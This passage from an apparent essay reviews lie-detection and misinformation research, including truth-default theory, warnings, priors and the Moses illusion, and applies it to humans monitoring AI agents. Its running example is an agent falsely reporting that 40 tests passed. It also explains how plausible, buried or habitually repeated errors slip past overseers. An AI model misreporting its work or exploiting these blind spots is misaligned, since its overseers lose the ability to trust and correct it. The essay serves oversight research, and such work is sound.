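The two sides also disagree about whether belief is passive. If belief is a guess, people should guess less when they don't have to. Street and a colleague let some judges answer "unsure" and found less truth bias among them than among judges who had to choose between lie and truth. This is good evidence about people who are already judging honesty, but much weaker evidence about the participants who never suspect a confederate, because offering "lie", "truth" and "unsure" as answers already raises the possibility of a lie.

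Street mainly objects that truth-default theory's list of triggers is open-ended. If anything that leads someone to suspect a lie counts as a trigger, no observation could show that a lie judgment had occurred without one. The objection has some merit. The theory gives no measure of how strong a trigger must be, so we can use it to rank the two versions of the 40-test report but not to predict how often monitors would catch either.

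The adaptive account also has difficulties. In one study that Street discusses, speakers' incentives perfectly revealed whether they were lying, and judges who knew only those incentives were almost always right. When judges could also observe the speakers' behaviour, their accuracy fell to just under 80%, because they gave weight to behaviour even though it was poorer evidence. Street replies that the account explains how people balance general and individuating information, but not how they choose among several pieces of individuating information.

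People can also neglect good statistical evidence. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* compared participants' suspicions about other players with a statistical model that predicted who had actually lied. The model relied on how far a player's claims departed from what was expected. Participants gave this too little weight and were swayed by whether they had lied themselves. A monitor who made better use of such evidence would catch more of the improbable claims, but a report that 40 routine tests passed is not improbable, so even the model would have had no basis for flagging it.

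The adaptive account raises a further problem for oversight. If people judge an agent partly by its record, they must estimate that record from the reports they have checked or later found to be wrong, so an overstatement they never discover counts as another honest report. An agent that often makes small, expected misstatements could therefore earn more trust over time, while a single blatant lie would damage its reputation at once. This is an inference from Street's account, not an experimental result, but it is a reason to audit a random sample of reports in full, including those that look fine.

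### What a warning does

In an experiment published in 1990, Levine and his professor Steve McCornack found that warning people about possible deception reduced their truth bias but did not remove it. About a decade later, Levine reinterpreted the result in light of the veracity effect. Suspicion made people more accurate about lies and less accurate about truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The results of a later experiment with three levels of suspicion also fitted these opposing effects better than the earlier idea that moderate suspicion is best.

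A warning tends to make a reluctant monitor suspicious rather than discerning, so they catch more lies but also wrongly doubt more honest statements. A lasting disposition to trust seems to work similarly. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reviews research finding that trusting people show more truth bias than others but are no better or worse at detecting deception.

In their review, *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) found that suspicion consistently reduced truth bias, but that its effects on accuracy varied. Several studies found little or no effect, and in one, suspicion made experts less accurate but not novices. In the registered report *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments*, whose design reviewers approved before they saw any results, a warning made no detectable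 difference to accuracy on either lies or truths, which suggests that even the effect on truth bias does not always appear.

Stel and colleagues also suspected that distrust might make people worse at detecting lies. They asked 93 students to watch eight videos of people denying a theft, half of them lying. Some students narrowed their eyes while watching, which a pilot study had linked to lower trust, and others opened them wide. The students who narrowed their eyes rated the honest speakers as more deceptive than the liars. Stel and colleagues think this was partly because these students relied more on false beliefs about the signs of lying.

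Levine objects that signs such as looking away or smiling are merely uninformative, so relying on them should push accuracy towards chance, not far below it. A likelier explanation is that the study had only eight speakers. A few people with a misleading manner, whom Levine calls mismatched, could produce a strong reversal in a group that small, and it would disappear in a larger one. A second study also found the reversal, but Levine's objection to the mechanism still seems right, and the result is a poor basis for telling monitors to be less distrustful.

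Warnings about AI have worked better in at least one experiment. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, some of which contained planted minor or major fabrications. Half the participants saw a notice with each answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The notice raised the share of minor fabrications that people rated inaccurate from 25% to 32%, and of major ones from 48% to 57%. Average ratings of the accurate answers stayed at about 4 out of 5, so the notice seems to have made people slightly better at telling fabricated answers from accurate ones, not just more inclined to object. Even with the notice, people missed about two-thirds of the minor fabrications.

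In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,223 participants in total, in which some people read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics. Warning people beforehand that AI systems can be biased and invent evidence lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally. It did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their views, though the second experiment hinted at a small benefit. A correction after the article, which said that its evidence was largely wrong and outlined criticisms of the theory, did reduce its influence. Only the warning and the correction together made people's views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had not read the misleading article.

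People's ability to check the claims for themselves probably explains much of the difference. Nahar's participants judged answers to general-knowledge questions, and many could recognise a wrong one once they thought about it. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their participants knew too little economics to find the flaws in the article. This fits Levine's view that deliberate thought helps when people can compare a message's content with known facts or its context, and does little otherwise. In the theory's terms, a warning can make someone suspicious, but they still need evidence before they can reject a particular claim.

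Most laboratory studies of warnings give suspicious people nothing to investigate, so they may understate how much a warning can help a monitor. Stel and colleagues distinguish suspicion, being unsure of another person's motives, from distrust, expecting bad ones. Suspicious people are more willing to seek further information. For the 40-test report, a warning could be very effective if it leads the monitor to open the log, but if it only makes the monitor read the sentence more sceptically, it will lower trust in honest and deceptive reports alike.

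### Does the presumption of honesty extend to machines?

Truth-default theory is about communication between people. It rests on the observation that most people are honest most of the time, and on the idea that conversation would be unworkable if listeners had to verify everything. Neither reason necessarily applies to AI systems, whose mistakes people have heard a lot about. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) nevertheless extends the theory to them. It opens with students who handed in references that an AI had made up, and argues that people do not consider whether information is true unless a trigger prompts them to.

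Some evidence suggests that people start out more sceptical. Participants in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* expected an automated fact-checker to be right only about 70% of the time. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found that people were systematically biased against AI when they evaluated justifications for moral and other choices. People may also be sceptical of online information in general. A meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants found that people reject true information online more often than they accept false information.

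People who distrust AI as a source do not always distrust what it writes. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) showed 405 people the same four health claims in one of three formats and asked them to rate each claim's credibility from 1 to 5.

| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
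| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| Conversation with ChatGPT | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The chatbot format made false claims more credible without doing the same for true ones, so people were worse at telling them apart. But forum posts had an even larger effect, which suggests that the conversational style mattered more than the AI label. There were only two true and two false claims, so the result could also depend on the examples chosen. In every format, people rated the false claims below the midpoint of the scale, so they were not accepting everything they read.

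None of these ratings can show whether people are in the truth-default, because asking someone how credible a claim is prompts them to consider whether it is true. Spearing and colleagues came closer to an unprompted test. They told participants that the study was about how people process information about economic affairs. Some participants then read an article under a human author's name and others read it under ChatGPT's, and neither group received a warning. To measure the article's influence, the researchers asked participants how far they agreed with statements about economics. The article influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not significant. However, the statistical support for no difference was weak, and agreeing with an argument about tax policy is not the same as accepting a factual report about completed work.

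A more direct test could adapt the confederate example. Researchers would give people an AI agent's report to use in some other task, without mentioning accuracy. Some people would get a report with a small error, and others would get one with a glaring error. Researchers would then count how many people in each group opened the log before using the result.

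## How much does belief depend on whether a claim was plausible beforehand?

A listener who learns little from a speaker's manner still has some idea of how likely the claim was beforehand. Most people will believe a colleague who says heavy traffic made them late, but not one who blames an escaped tiger in the same tone. Bayes's rule shows how much of the listener's conclusion comes from this prior plausibility and how much from evidence such as tone.

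### The prior and the evidence

For a false claim, the rule gives

P(false, given the evidence) = P(evidence, if false) × P(false) ÷ P(evidence)

and for a true one,

P(true, given the evidence) = P(evidence, if true) × P(true) ÷ P(evidence)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(evidence), which is the same in both. That leaves

odds of false after the evidence = odds of false beforehand × likelihood ratio

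Suppose every false claim is a lie, and a judge's only evidence is an impression that the speaker is lying, which has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in the laboratory studies described earlier. The judge has this impression about two false claims. The first seemed 5% likely to be false beforehand, or odds of 1:19. Multiplying by 1.2 gives odds of 1.2:19, or about 6%. The second seemed 95% likely to be false, so its odds rise from 19:1 to 22.8:1, or about 96%. The judge believes the first claim and rejects the second, although both speakers seemed equally dishonest.

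| Chance that the claim is false, beforehand | After evidence with a ratio of 1.2 | After evidence with a ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 24% |
| 50% | 55% | 86% |
| 95% | 96% | 99% |

The last column uses the likelihood ratio of the discerning monitor in the earlier invented example. Even when that monitor is suspicious, the plausible claim is still more likely true than false. A ratio of 19 would make the two equally likely. Physical evidence can easily be that strong. Suppose a log always lists 38 results when an agent skips two of 40 tests, but does so in only one run in 1,000 when all 40 tests run. Seeing 38 results then raises the probability that the agent's report is false from 5% to about 98%.

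### Prior plausibility is different from the base rate of deception

The example left out one piece of evidence, the speaker's choice to make the claim. The strength of that evidence depends on how honest the speaker is. Honesty and plausibility are easy to confuse because a listener who knows nothing about a claim can judge it only by the speaker's record.

Suppose an agent does 1,000 routine jobs and 1,000 difficult ones. All the tests pass on 95% of the routine jobs but only 5% of the difficult ones. When all the tests pass, the agent says so. When any fail, it admits this 80% of the time and falsely reports success the other 20%.

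| | Routine jobs | Difficult jobs |
|---|---|---|
| True reports of success | 950 | 50 |
| False reports of success | 10 | 190 |
| Honest reports of failure | 40 | 760 |
| Share of success reports that are false | 1% | 79% |

Of the agent's 2,000 reports, 200 are deceptive, a base rate of 10%. But a monitor who applied that rate to every report of success would be too suspicious of the routine jobs and far too trusting of the difficult ones. The agent is equally willing to misreport a failure on either kind of job, and it writes the same sentence for both. Its reports of success are less reliable on difficult jobs because the tests were less likely to pass.

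### Why people judge news better than strangers' lies

Unlike most statements in lie-detection experiments, news stories can be compared with what people already know, and people judge them much better. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 effects from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated the accuracy of real news items, some true and some false, with the false ones identified mostly by fact-checkers. On average, they rated the true items 1.12 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22), and true items were rated higher in 298 of the 303 effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unweighted average ratings were about 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news.

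Some cues to false news are fairly reliable. False stories tend to be more surprising, sensational and politically slanted than true ones, and people's trust in news outlets agrees well with fact-checkers' ratings. Headline content seems to have mattered more than the outlet, since people were not significantly better at telling true news from false in studies that displayed the source than in studies that didn't. This evidence is only suggestive because the comparison is across different studies.

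Participants also leaned towards disbelief, the opposite of the usual truth bias. They were slightly better at rating false news as inaccurate than at rating true news as accurate, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay suggest that low public trust in journalism and the social media format of many of the headlines may explain this, which fits Street's adaptive account.

The 1.12 for news and the standardized effect of 0.40 that Bond and DePaulo found for lies measure different things, so the ratio between them has no clear meaning. The 0.40 comes from choices between "lie" and "truth", whereas most of the news studies used rating scales. Someone who rates a false headline 3 out of 4 and a true one 4 out of 4 believes both, yet still adds to the measured gap. News studies with a yes-or-no question found a smaller effect, about 0.9 compared with 1.3 for four-point scales.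 This is still well above 0.40, so people probably are better at judging news than at detecting lies.

The results also depend on how headlines are chosen. Most studies took their false items from sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, whose staff probably pick stories that already look doubtful or have drawn public attention. Three papers instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, and people or fact-checkers rated them soon afterwards. Participants in these studies, 10,170 people in the United States, were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and tended to believe too much. Low-grade deception resembles these unselected headlines more than the stories that fact-checking sites select.

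### Experiments that vary plausibility

True and false headlines differ in many ways, so the news studies cannot isolate the effect of plausibility. Giving the same false claim to people with different expectations can. In *Planting False Childhood Memories*, Pezdek and colleagues (1997) gave 29 Catholic and 22 Jewish high school students descriptions of events that had supposedly happened to them at age eight. Three events were real and two were invented, one involving a Catholic ritual and the other a Jewish ritual.

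Seven Catholic students and no Jewish students remembered only the invented Catholic ritual. Three Jewish students and one Catholic student remembered only the Jewish one, and two students remembered both. Everyone read about both rituals, so a difference in wording cannot explain why each group tended to accept a different one.

In a second experiment, 20 people each tried to convince a younger sibling or close relative of two invented childhood events, being lost in a shopping mall and receiving an enema. Three relatives came to remember being lost in the mall, and none remembered the enema. The numbers in both experiments are small. Familiarity may also have had a second effect, since a Catholic student can picture a Catholic ritual in more detail and might mistake that picture for a memory.

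In *The Effect of Plausibility and Suggested Event Frequency*, Moldoveanu, Shahvaroughi and colleagues (2026) falsely told 103 people that they had earlier reported an event, and measured belief in the event separately from memory of it. When people were told the event had happened once, they believed in it more strongly if it was more plausible, but their ratings of how well they remembered it did not differ by plausibility. When they were told it had happened repeatedly, plausibility made no clear difference even to belief. Plausibility therefore seems to make people more willing to accept that something happened, whether or not they form a memory of it.

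Errors in written texts show a similar pattern. Hinze, Slaten and colleagues (2014), in *Pilgrims sailing the Titanic*, studied what readers learn from errors planted in fictional stories. Houts (2021), in *Facts from Fiction*, a master's thesis that builds on this work, gives the example of Abraham Lincoln's assassin. The plausible error names Lee Oswald, and the implausible one names Andrew Johnson. Readers of plausible errors later did worse on general-knowledge questions about the same facts and accepted those errors almost as readily as the truth. Readers were less likely to repeat the implausible errors.

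The example also shows that "plausible" can mean either likely beforehand or similar to the truth. Oswald was born more than 70 years after Lincoln died, whereas Johnson was Lincoln's vice-president, so someone who worked out the dates would find Oswald the more absurd choice. His name seems to fit because he, like the real assassin, is famous for killing a president. Hinze's result therefore mixes the effect of prior plausibility with that of similarity to the truth. Such similarity can hide an error even from people who know the correct answer.

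Houts then ran an experiment that comes close to comparing low-grade deception with blatant lies. Students read 18 stories containing statements about the real world. Each statement was true, a "small lie" or a "big lie", such as that the largest ocean is the Pacific (true), the Atlantic (small lie) or the Red Sea (big lie). In the data from 128 students, they were significantly more likely to answer a later test question with a small lie they had read than with a big one. However, they weren't significantly more or less likely to answer correctly after a small lie than after a big one. Students seem to have absorbed the small lies more, but the experiment doesn't establish that small lies did more damage to what they already knew.

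### Does a blatant lie put readers on guard?

Houts also varied what came before the critical statement. In half the stories, the narrator first made two true statements, and in the other half two big lies, such as that the Pilgrims arrived on the Titanic. The big lies had no detectable effect on how often students repeated a later small lie, although one would expect them to make readers more careful. But when the later statement was true, students who had read the big lies answered the corresponding question correctly about ten percentage points less often, so the lies seem to have made the narrator less persuasive only when the narrator was right.

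This was a single student experiment with fewer than the 180 participants Houts had calculated were needed to detect such an interaction reliably, so it could have missed a modest protective effect. Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* describes five larger experiments, with nearly 5,500 participants, in which people who had seen blatantly false claims were more likely, not less, to believe unrelated falsehoods that were more ambiguous. This may be because a moderately doubtful headline looks reasonable next to an outrageous one.

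A blatant falsehood can still harm its speaker's credibility. Wertgen and Richter (2020), in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, had people read short stories in which an expert or a non-expert stated something plainly wrong, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Readers rated the expert as less credible than the non-expert who made the same mistake. If a monitor catches an AI agent in one absurd claim, it has good reason to check the agent's other reports against the logs, since the remaining errors may still not stand out.

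### Does it matter who makes a plausible claim?

A speaker's reputation seems to matter most when the claim is surprising. Foy, LoCasto and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Would a madman have been so wise as this?*, using short stories in which one character makes a claim that later events confirm or contradict. People usually read a sentence more slowly when it conflicts with what they have accepted, so reading times indirectly measure belief.

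In the first experiment, the claims were unlikely, such as Rodney saying at a party that there are wolves in the backyard. When Rodney was sober, readers slowed down if his friend then looked outside and saw only people, which suggests that they had believed him. When he had taken a hallucinogen, they slowed down if the friend did see wolves. In the second experiment, the claims were ordinary, such as Rodney saying that it is raining, and readers slowed down at contradictions whether or not the speaker was credible. They read the claim itself more slowly when an unreliable character made it, so they had noticed the problem with the source, but they seem to have accepted the claim anyway.

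The two experiments may differ in more than plausibility. In another story, Bob is a mechanic known for cheating his customers. In the first experiment, he tells a customer that her brakes need replacing, which would earn him money. In the second, he tells her that traffic will be bad on the way home, which he gains nothing by lying about. Readers may have believed him about the traffic because he had no motive to deceive, and truth-default theory treats such a motive as a separate trigger for suspicion. An AI agent that reports success on a routine job differs from Bob talking about traffic, because training may have rewarded it for reporting success. So the experiments give some reason to expect people to accept routine claims from unreliable agents, but they don't test routine claims that are also self-serving.

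In a third experiment, Foy and colleagues asked readers directly what they believed about Edgar Allan Poe's *The Tell-Tale Heart*, whose narrator commits a murder and insists that he is sane. Readers did not believe he was sane. In the original ending, he hears the dead man's heart beating under the floor, which readers gave a median believability rating of 1 out of 7. Foy and colleagues wrote another ending in which he sees a spreading bloodstain, and readers gave that a 5. When the police in the story also seemed to notice the stain, the rating was 5, compared with 3 when they did not. The same support from the police did not make the beating heart more believable.

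Across 12 of the narrator's claims, how believable readers found each claim in the story correlated at 0.80 with how plausible other people found it without the story. Readers thought the narrator was mad but still judged his claims largely one by one.

### Do people remember what was false, or guess from plausibility?

A monitor who finds an error in a report may need to remember it weeks later, when the same claim appears in another document. Ford and Nadarevic (2025) tested this kind of memory in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*. They showed 328 people statements about foreign countries, each followed by the word "true", the word "false" or a question mark. The statements included plausible falsehoods, such as that Dubai has the most skyscrapers of any city, and implausible truths, such as that you can marry a dead person in France. After a short break,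 participants tried to recall which statements they had seen and how each had been labelled.

Earlier research found that people more often correctly label plausible statements as true than as false, and that the reverse holds, more weakly, for implausible ones. Ford and Nadarevic found the same pattern on the measure used in that research, but not on the measure they had chosen in advance, so the overall effect is modest. They then used a statistical model that treats each answer as the result of memory, guessing or both, and estimates how often each occurred.

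Plausibility affected guessing most clearly. When participants recognised a statement but had forgotten its label, and guessed that it had carried a verdict, they guessed "true" 54% of the time for plausible statements and 29% for implausible ones. By contrast, participants remembered a verdict better when it surprised them. This difference was much clearer for implausible statements (77% for truths, 62% for falsehoods) than for plausible ones (76% for falsehoods, 73% for truths).

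People therefore remember a correction only slightly better when the false claim was plausible, and once they forget the correction, they tend to guess that the claim was true. A written list of known errors would avoid this problem.

The study also offers some evidence that people process plausibility and base rates differently. In an earlier experiment, Nadarevic and a colleague varied the share of statements labelled true but kept all the statements moderately plausible. People remembered statements better when the labels were unexpected, but they didn't remember the labels themselves any better. When Ford and Nadarevic instead varied the plausibility of individual statements, unexpected labels improved memory for the labels but not for the statements. In both studies, people who had forgotten a label guessed the one they expected.

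### Why relying on priors is usually sensible

Believing whatever fits one's expectations is far more efficient than checking every claim. In *Believing Things That Are Not True*, a review of research on misinformation, Marsh and Yang argue that it even makes sense to accept a statement that is only roughly right, because people often make small mistakes in everyday speech. If a colleague calls Wednesday's meeting "Tuesday's meeting", it is usually better to follow the point than to dispute the day.

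Familiarity is a useful guide to truth for a similar reason. The question of which city is the capital of the United States has one true answer and countless false ones, so people have encountered the true answer far more often than any particular false one. A statement that feels familiar is therefore more likely to be true.

Plausibility can give a false claim a large advantage. Suppose a reader judges some claims 5% likely to be false and others 95% likely, and both estimates are accurate. The reader accepts all the claims in the first group, including the 5% that are false, and rejects all those in the second.

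| | Plausible claims | Implausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| True | 855 | 5 |
| False | 45 | 95 |
| Reader's decision | Accept | Reject |
| Mistakes | 45 | 5 |

This reader is right 95% of the time while ignoring how the speakers behave. The reader catches 95 of the 140 false claims and wrongly rejects only 5 of the 860 true ones, which gives a d′ of about 3, compared with 0.24 for judges in lie-detection experiments. A vague sense that a speaker is dishonest would change none of the decisions, because a likelihood ratio of 1.2 moves the probabilities only to 6% and 96%.

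All 45 of the false claims that get through are plausible ones, and thinking harder about the same evidence would not catch them.

### When the prior is wrong

The reader in the table did well because their expectations were accurate. Suppose instead that a monitor thinks an agent's tests are 95% likely to pass because they have passed every day for a month. But this morning the agent rewrote the code they test, and the true chance is only 50%. If the agent falsely reports success, the monitor accepts the report because it matches the monitor's mistaken expectation.

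A speaker can also make a reader's expectations inaccurate by changing which claims they make. Suppose the source of the 1,000 claims replaces the 95 implausible false ones, which the reader always rejects, with 95 plausible false ones. The base rate of false claims is still 14%, but the reader now accepts all 140 false claims and still rejects the five surprising truths. Accuracy falls to about 86%, and the hit rate falls from 68% to zero. The reader's general knowledge of the world hasn't changed, but about 14% of plausible claims from this source are now false, while the reader still assumes 5%.

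A human liar might make this change on purpose, but an AI system could make it without planning to if people reward reports they find convincing and penalize those they can see are wrong, or if the system learns to give answers that agree with the user. This is the most serious objection to relying on priors in oversight, because the defence of doing so assumes that errors are unrelated to what the reader expects, and training on human approval can make that assumption false.

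Strong expectations also lead people to reject surprising truths. Pfänder and Altay examined 31 samples in which participants rated the accuracy of news that suited their politics and news that did not. People separated true from false about equally well in both cases, but they rated news that did not suit their politics as less accurate, whether or not it was true. They showed no significant bias towards believing or disbelieving news that did suit their politics. Their expectations mostly made them miss true information from the other side. Because most people read far more true news than false, Pfänder and Altay suggest that this mistake may harm the accuracy of people's beliefs more than falling for false stories does.

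An overseer can make the same mistake. Suppose an honest agent reports that a project's tests have passed for a month only because a faulty setting made the testing tool skip them. The overseer has seen passing results every day and may well decide that the agent is confused. If a dishonest agent found the same fault and wrote "All 40 tests ran and passed", the overseer would have no reason to check.

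## Why do near-correct errors get past people who know the right answer?

Prior plausibility explains why people accept false claims they can't check, but people also accept claims that contradict something they know. If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took onto his ark, people usually say "two", even if they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. A monitor could make the same mistake by opening a log that lists 38 results and then approving a report that gives 40.

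Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the illusion in 1981. They told participants that some questions might be faulty and impossible to answer, and included four like the one about Moses. Participants who knew the relevant facts still answered 52.3% of these questions as if nothing were wrong, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020). In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether each was true. Participants missed 26.5% of the errors.

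A monitor who must approve or reject a report has a task closer to the true-or-false format. One who reads the report to find out what to do next is more like someone answering a question, and so may miss more errors.

### Simple explanations that don't hold up

*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) reviews several simple explanations and the evidence against them, most of it from experiments by Reder and Kusbit (1991).

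Politeness doesn't seem to explain why people let these errors pass. If people noticed an error and politely answered the question the speaker must have meant, ignoring the error would take an extra step, so flagging it should be easier. But in Reder and Kusbit's study, participants told to ignore small errors and answer anyway were faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to flag faulty questions. Speckmann and Unkelbach removed the need for politeness by offering "can't say" as an answer to every question. Their 98 students still gave the expected answer to an average of 9.7 of 20 faulty questions, and chose "can't say" for only 7.9.

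People who miss the error do not seem to be skimming past the wrong word. When Reder and Kusbit measured reading times word by word, participants spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it.

Failure to recall the right fact in time doesn't seem to explain the missed errors, because studying the facts beforehand made participants faster and more accurate on ordinary questions but no better at catching errors. Ignorance also explains little. In another experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach followed the faulty questions with direct ones, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark. Excluding the facts that a participant didn't know lowered the share of missed errors only from 54% to 52%.

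### A quick comparison, then a closer look

Kamas and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, partial matching. A question calls up a memory, here the story of the ark, and the reader quickly compares the two. If they overlap enough, the reader answers. Otherwise, the reader inspects the question more closely and may find the wrong word.

Suppose a reader compares ten features of a question with memory and answers it if at least eight match. Song and Schwarz (2008) point out in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* that Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God related to water. Replacing Noah with Moses might therefore leave nine features that match. Replacing Noah with Richard Nixon might leave only six, and the reader would look again.

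A reader who required all ten features to match would notice that "Moses" is wrong, but would also stop at harmless wording, such as "boat" instead of "ark". People often ask about a fact in different words from the ones the listener learned, so a listener who insisted on exact matches would often fail to find an answer. In signal detection terms, a stricter threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

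To get better at telling the wrong name from the right one, readers have to compare the features that distinguish them. Kamas and colleagues tried to prompt this comparison by first asking a question that stressed a difference between the two terms. Participants then missed 30% of the errors, compared with 42% after an irrelevant question, according to *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis that tabulates two decades of these experiments.

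### Why Moses passes and Nixon doesn't

Erickson and Mattson varied the wrong name in a third experiment, and the illusion disappeared when they used Nixon. In their other results, which Büttner tabulates, participants missed 36% of the errors with the basic substitutes, 33% with a set chosen for similar meaning, and 13.5% with a set chosen for similar sound. Almost nobody missed three of the four sound-alikes, but 53% missed the fourth. Speckmann and Unkelbach give a higher figure for this experiment, 52.3%, which is identical to the result of the first one. Either way, the rate depends heavily on the words a researcher chooses.

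A later, more direct comparison by van Oostendorp and de Mul found that people missed 29% of errors when the wrong name was closely related to the right one and 16% when it was only distantly related. Van Oostendorp and Kok then strengthened the wrong name's connection to the rest of the sentence. Before the test, they had some participants memorise word pairs that linked the name to something else in the sentence, much like learning to answer "Moses" to the word "ark".

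| Errors missed | No training | After learning the link |
|---|---|---|
| Distantly related name | 17% | 32% |
| Closely related name | 30% | 44% |

The training added about 15 percentage points in both rows, so people can overlook a word just because they have learned to connect it with the topic. An agent that used the same slightly wrong term in every report might gradually lead its monitor to overlook the error.

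Whether people notice an error also depends on the rest of the sentence. Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash, which makes no sense because survivors are alive. Between 26% and 46% of people noticed the error when the crash involved a plane, depending on the wording, compared with 73% to 93% when it involved a bicycle. The error was the same, but people associate burials with air disasters much more than with bicycle accidents.

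In another version, Barton and Sanford asked about burying the "surviving dead", and only 23% of people noticed the contradiction. In truth-default theory, self-contradiction is one of the triggers for suspicion, but it can't make readers suspicious if they don't notice it.

### What makes people notice more

Paying people to be accurate barely helps them spot faulty questions. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran two experiments with 613 students in total. Some could earn up to €12 for correct answers but lost money for each wrong one. On average, they answered 7.8 of the 20 faulty questions as if they were sound, compared with 8.9 for students who earned nothing extra. Most of that difference came from answering "don't know", which cost them nothing. They correctly flagged 9.1 faulty questions, compared with 8.8 for the other students, and both groups wrongly flagged about the same number of sound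 questions.

These averages correspond to a d′ of about 1.12 with the money and 1.06 without it. Both are far above the 0.24 for judges in lie-detection experiments, probably because the students knew most of the relevant facts. But the money hardly helped them use that knowledge, so laziness can't be the main reason for the illusion.

Experts in the subject do miss fewer of these errors, according to research that Speckmann and Unkelbach cite. This fits the partial-match account, since an expert knows more features that distinguish two similar terms.

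Instructions can also help people catch errors. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues asked people only to judge whether questions were accurately phrased. Büttner reports that people missed 18% of the errors when the instructions stressed accuracy and 33% when they gave speed and accuracy equal weight. When Baker and Wagner asked readers to underline false information in short paragraphs, they found between 69% and 80% of it. In a study by Kamas and colleagues, people who only had to look for errors caught 62% of them, while people who also had to answer the questions caught 40%. Büttner notes that at least some of this difference seems to reflect the first group's greater readiness to flag questions.

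The same doubt applies to drawing attention to the incorrect word. Brédart and Modolo found that people missed 9% of errors in sentences like "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", but 34% when the sentence stressed something else, such as the number of animals. Kamas and colleagues suspected that emphasis merely makes people more willing to object. They had students study the facts beforehand, with either "NOAH" or "TWO" in capitals. The students later missed 24% of errors after studying "NOAH" and 33% after "TWO", but their ability to distinguish errors from correct wording did not differ significantly. They scored 0.90 and 0.87 on an index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

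That experiment had usable data from only 27 students, so it could easily have missed a small improvement. In a later experiment, Kamas and colleagues put the wrong word itself in capitals, and Büttner reports better discrimination as well as a greater readiness to flag, so emphasis probably has both effects.

A writer can also draw attention away from an error by putting it in a subordinate clause. Baker and Wagner found that listeners caught 89% of false details in the main clause of a sentence, compared with 81% in a subordinate clause. In the sentence "The login page, which passed all 40 tests, now loads twice as fast," readers are less likely to examine the claim about testing.

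### Hard print and slow reading

Song and Schwarz tried making questions harder to read. They gave 32 students the Moses question after an ordinary one about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. Some students read both questions in clear black type and others in a grey, script-like font.

| | Clear print | Hard-to-read print |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "two" to the Moses question | 15 of 17 | 8 of 15 |
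| Flagged the Moses question as faulty | 1 of 17 | 6 of 15 |
| Correctly answered "Switzerland" | 15 of 17 | 8 of 15 |
| Flagged the Switzerland question as faulty | 0 of 17 | 0 of 15 |

The hard print helped students catch the error. None of them wrongly flagged the ordinary question, but far fewer answered it correctly. Song and Schwarz suggest that hard print makes a question feel less familiar, so people are less willing to trust the first answer that comes to mind, right or wrong.

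In a second experiment, 60 students read a question that confused Joshua with Jonah, whom a great fish swallowed. Hard-to-read print cut the share who answered as if the question were sound from 47% to 23%. Correct answers to a sound question about Switzerland also fell, from 63% to 50%, but that drop could easily be chance. Each experiment used only one faulty question and one sound one, so they are weak evidence that printing AI agents' reports in hard-to-read type would help people catch errors.

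There is better evidence that reading slowly helps people notice these errors. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, studied the misinformation effect, in which people who witness an event and then read false details about it later report those details as part of the event. In their first experiment, 180 students saw slides of a wallet theft and then read an account of it. Half of them read a version with near-correct errors, such as a restaurant sign where the slides had shown a tavern sign. In a later test with two answers to each question, these students chose the false detail 44% of the time, compared with 29% for the others.

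Students who read the account more slowly resisted the false details better. Slow readers might differ from fast ones in other ways, so in further experiments Tousignant and colleagues told people how fast to read. Those who read slowly noticed more discrepancies and were less likely to accept the false details.

People don't always need extra time to catch these errors. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had people answer under time pressure while doing a second mental task, then answer again with no time limit. Some caught the error on the first try. Those who missed it tended to be less confident in their answers than people were on ordinary questions, even in the first round. If monitors show the same pattern, it would be worth asking them how sure they are of each claim they accept and checking the ones they are even slightly unsure about.

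### Loftus's blatant falsehood

Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, tested whether a minor but obvious flaw, such as a typo or a missing word, makes readers more careful, as difficult print may. They put these flaws in sentences that also contained an error like the one about Moses. Across three studies, the extra flaw seemed to distract people from the error in meaning, and they found no clear evidence that noticing the flaw made anyone read more deeply.

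Researchers often cited an experiment that Elizabeth Loftus published in 1979 as evidence that spotting a blatant falsehood puts people on guard against subtler ones. Participants witnessed an event and then read an account of it that contained several subtle false details. For some of them, the account also included a blatant falsehood. These participants rejected the blatant falsehood and were also less likely than the others to accept the subtle ones.

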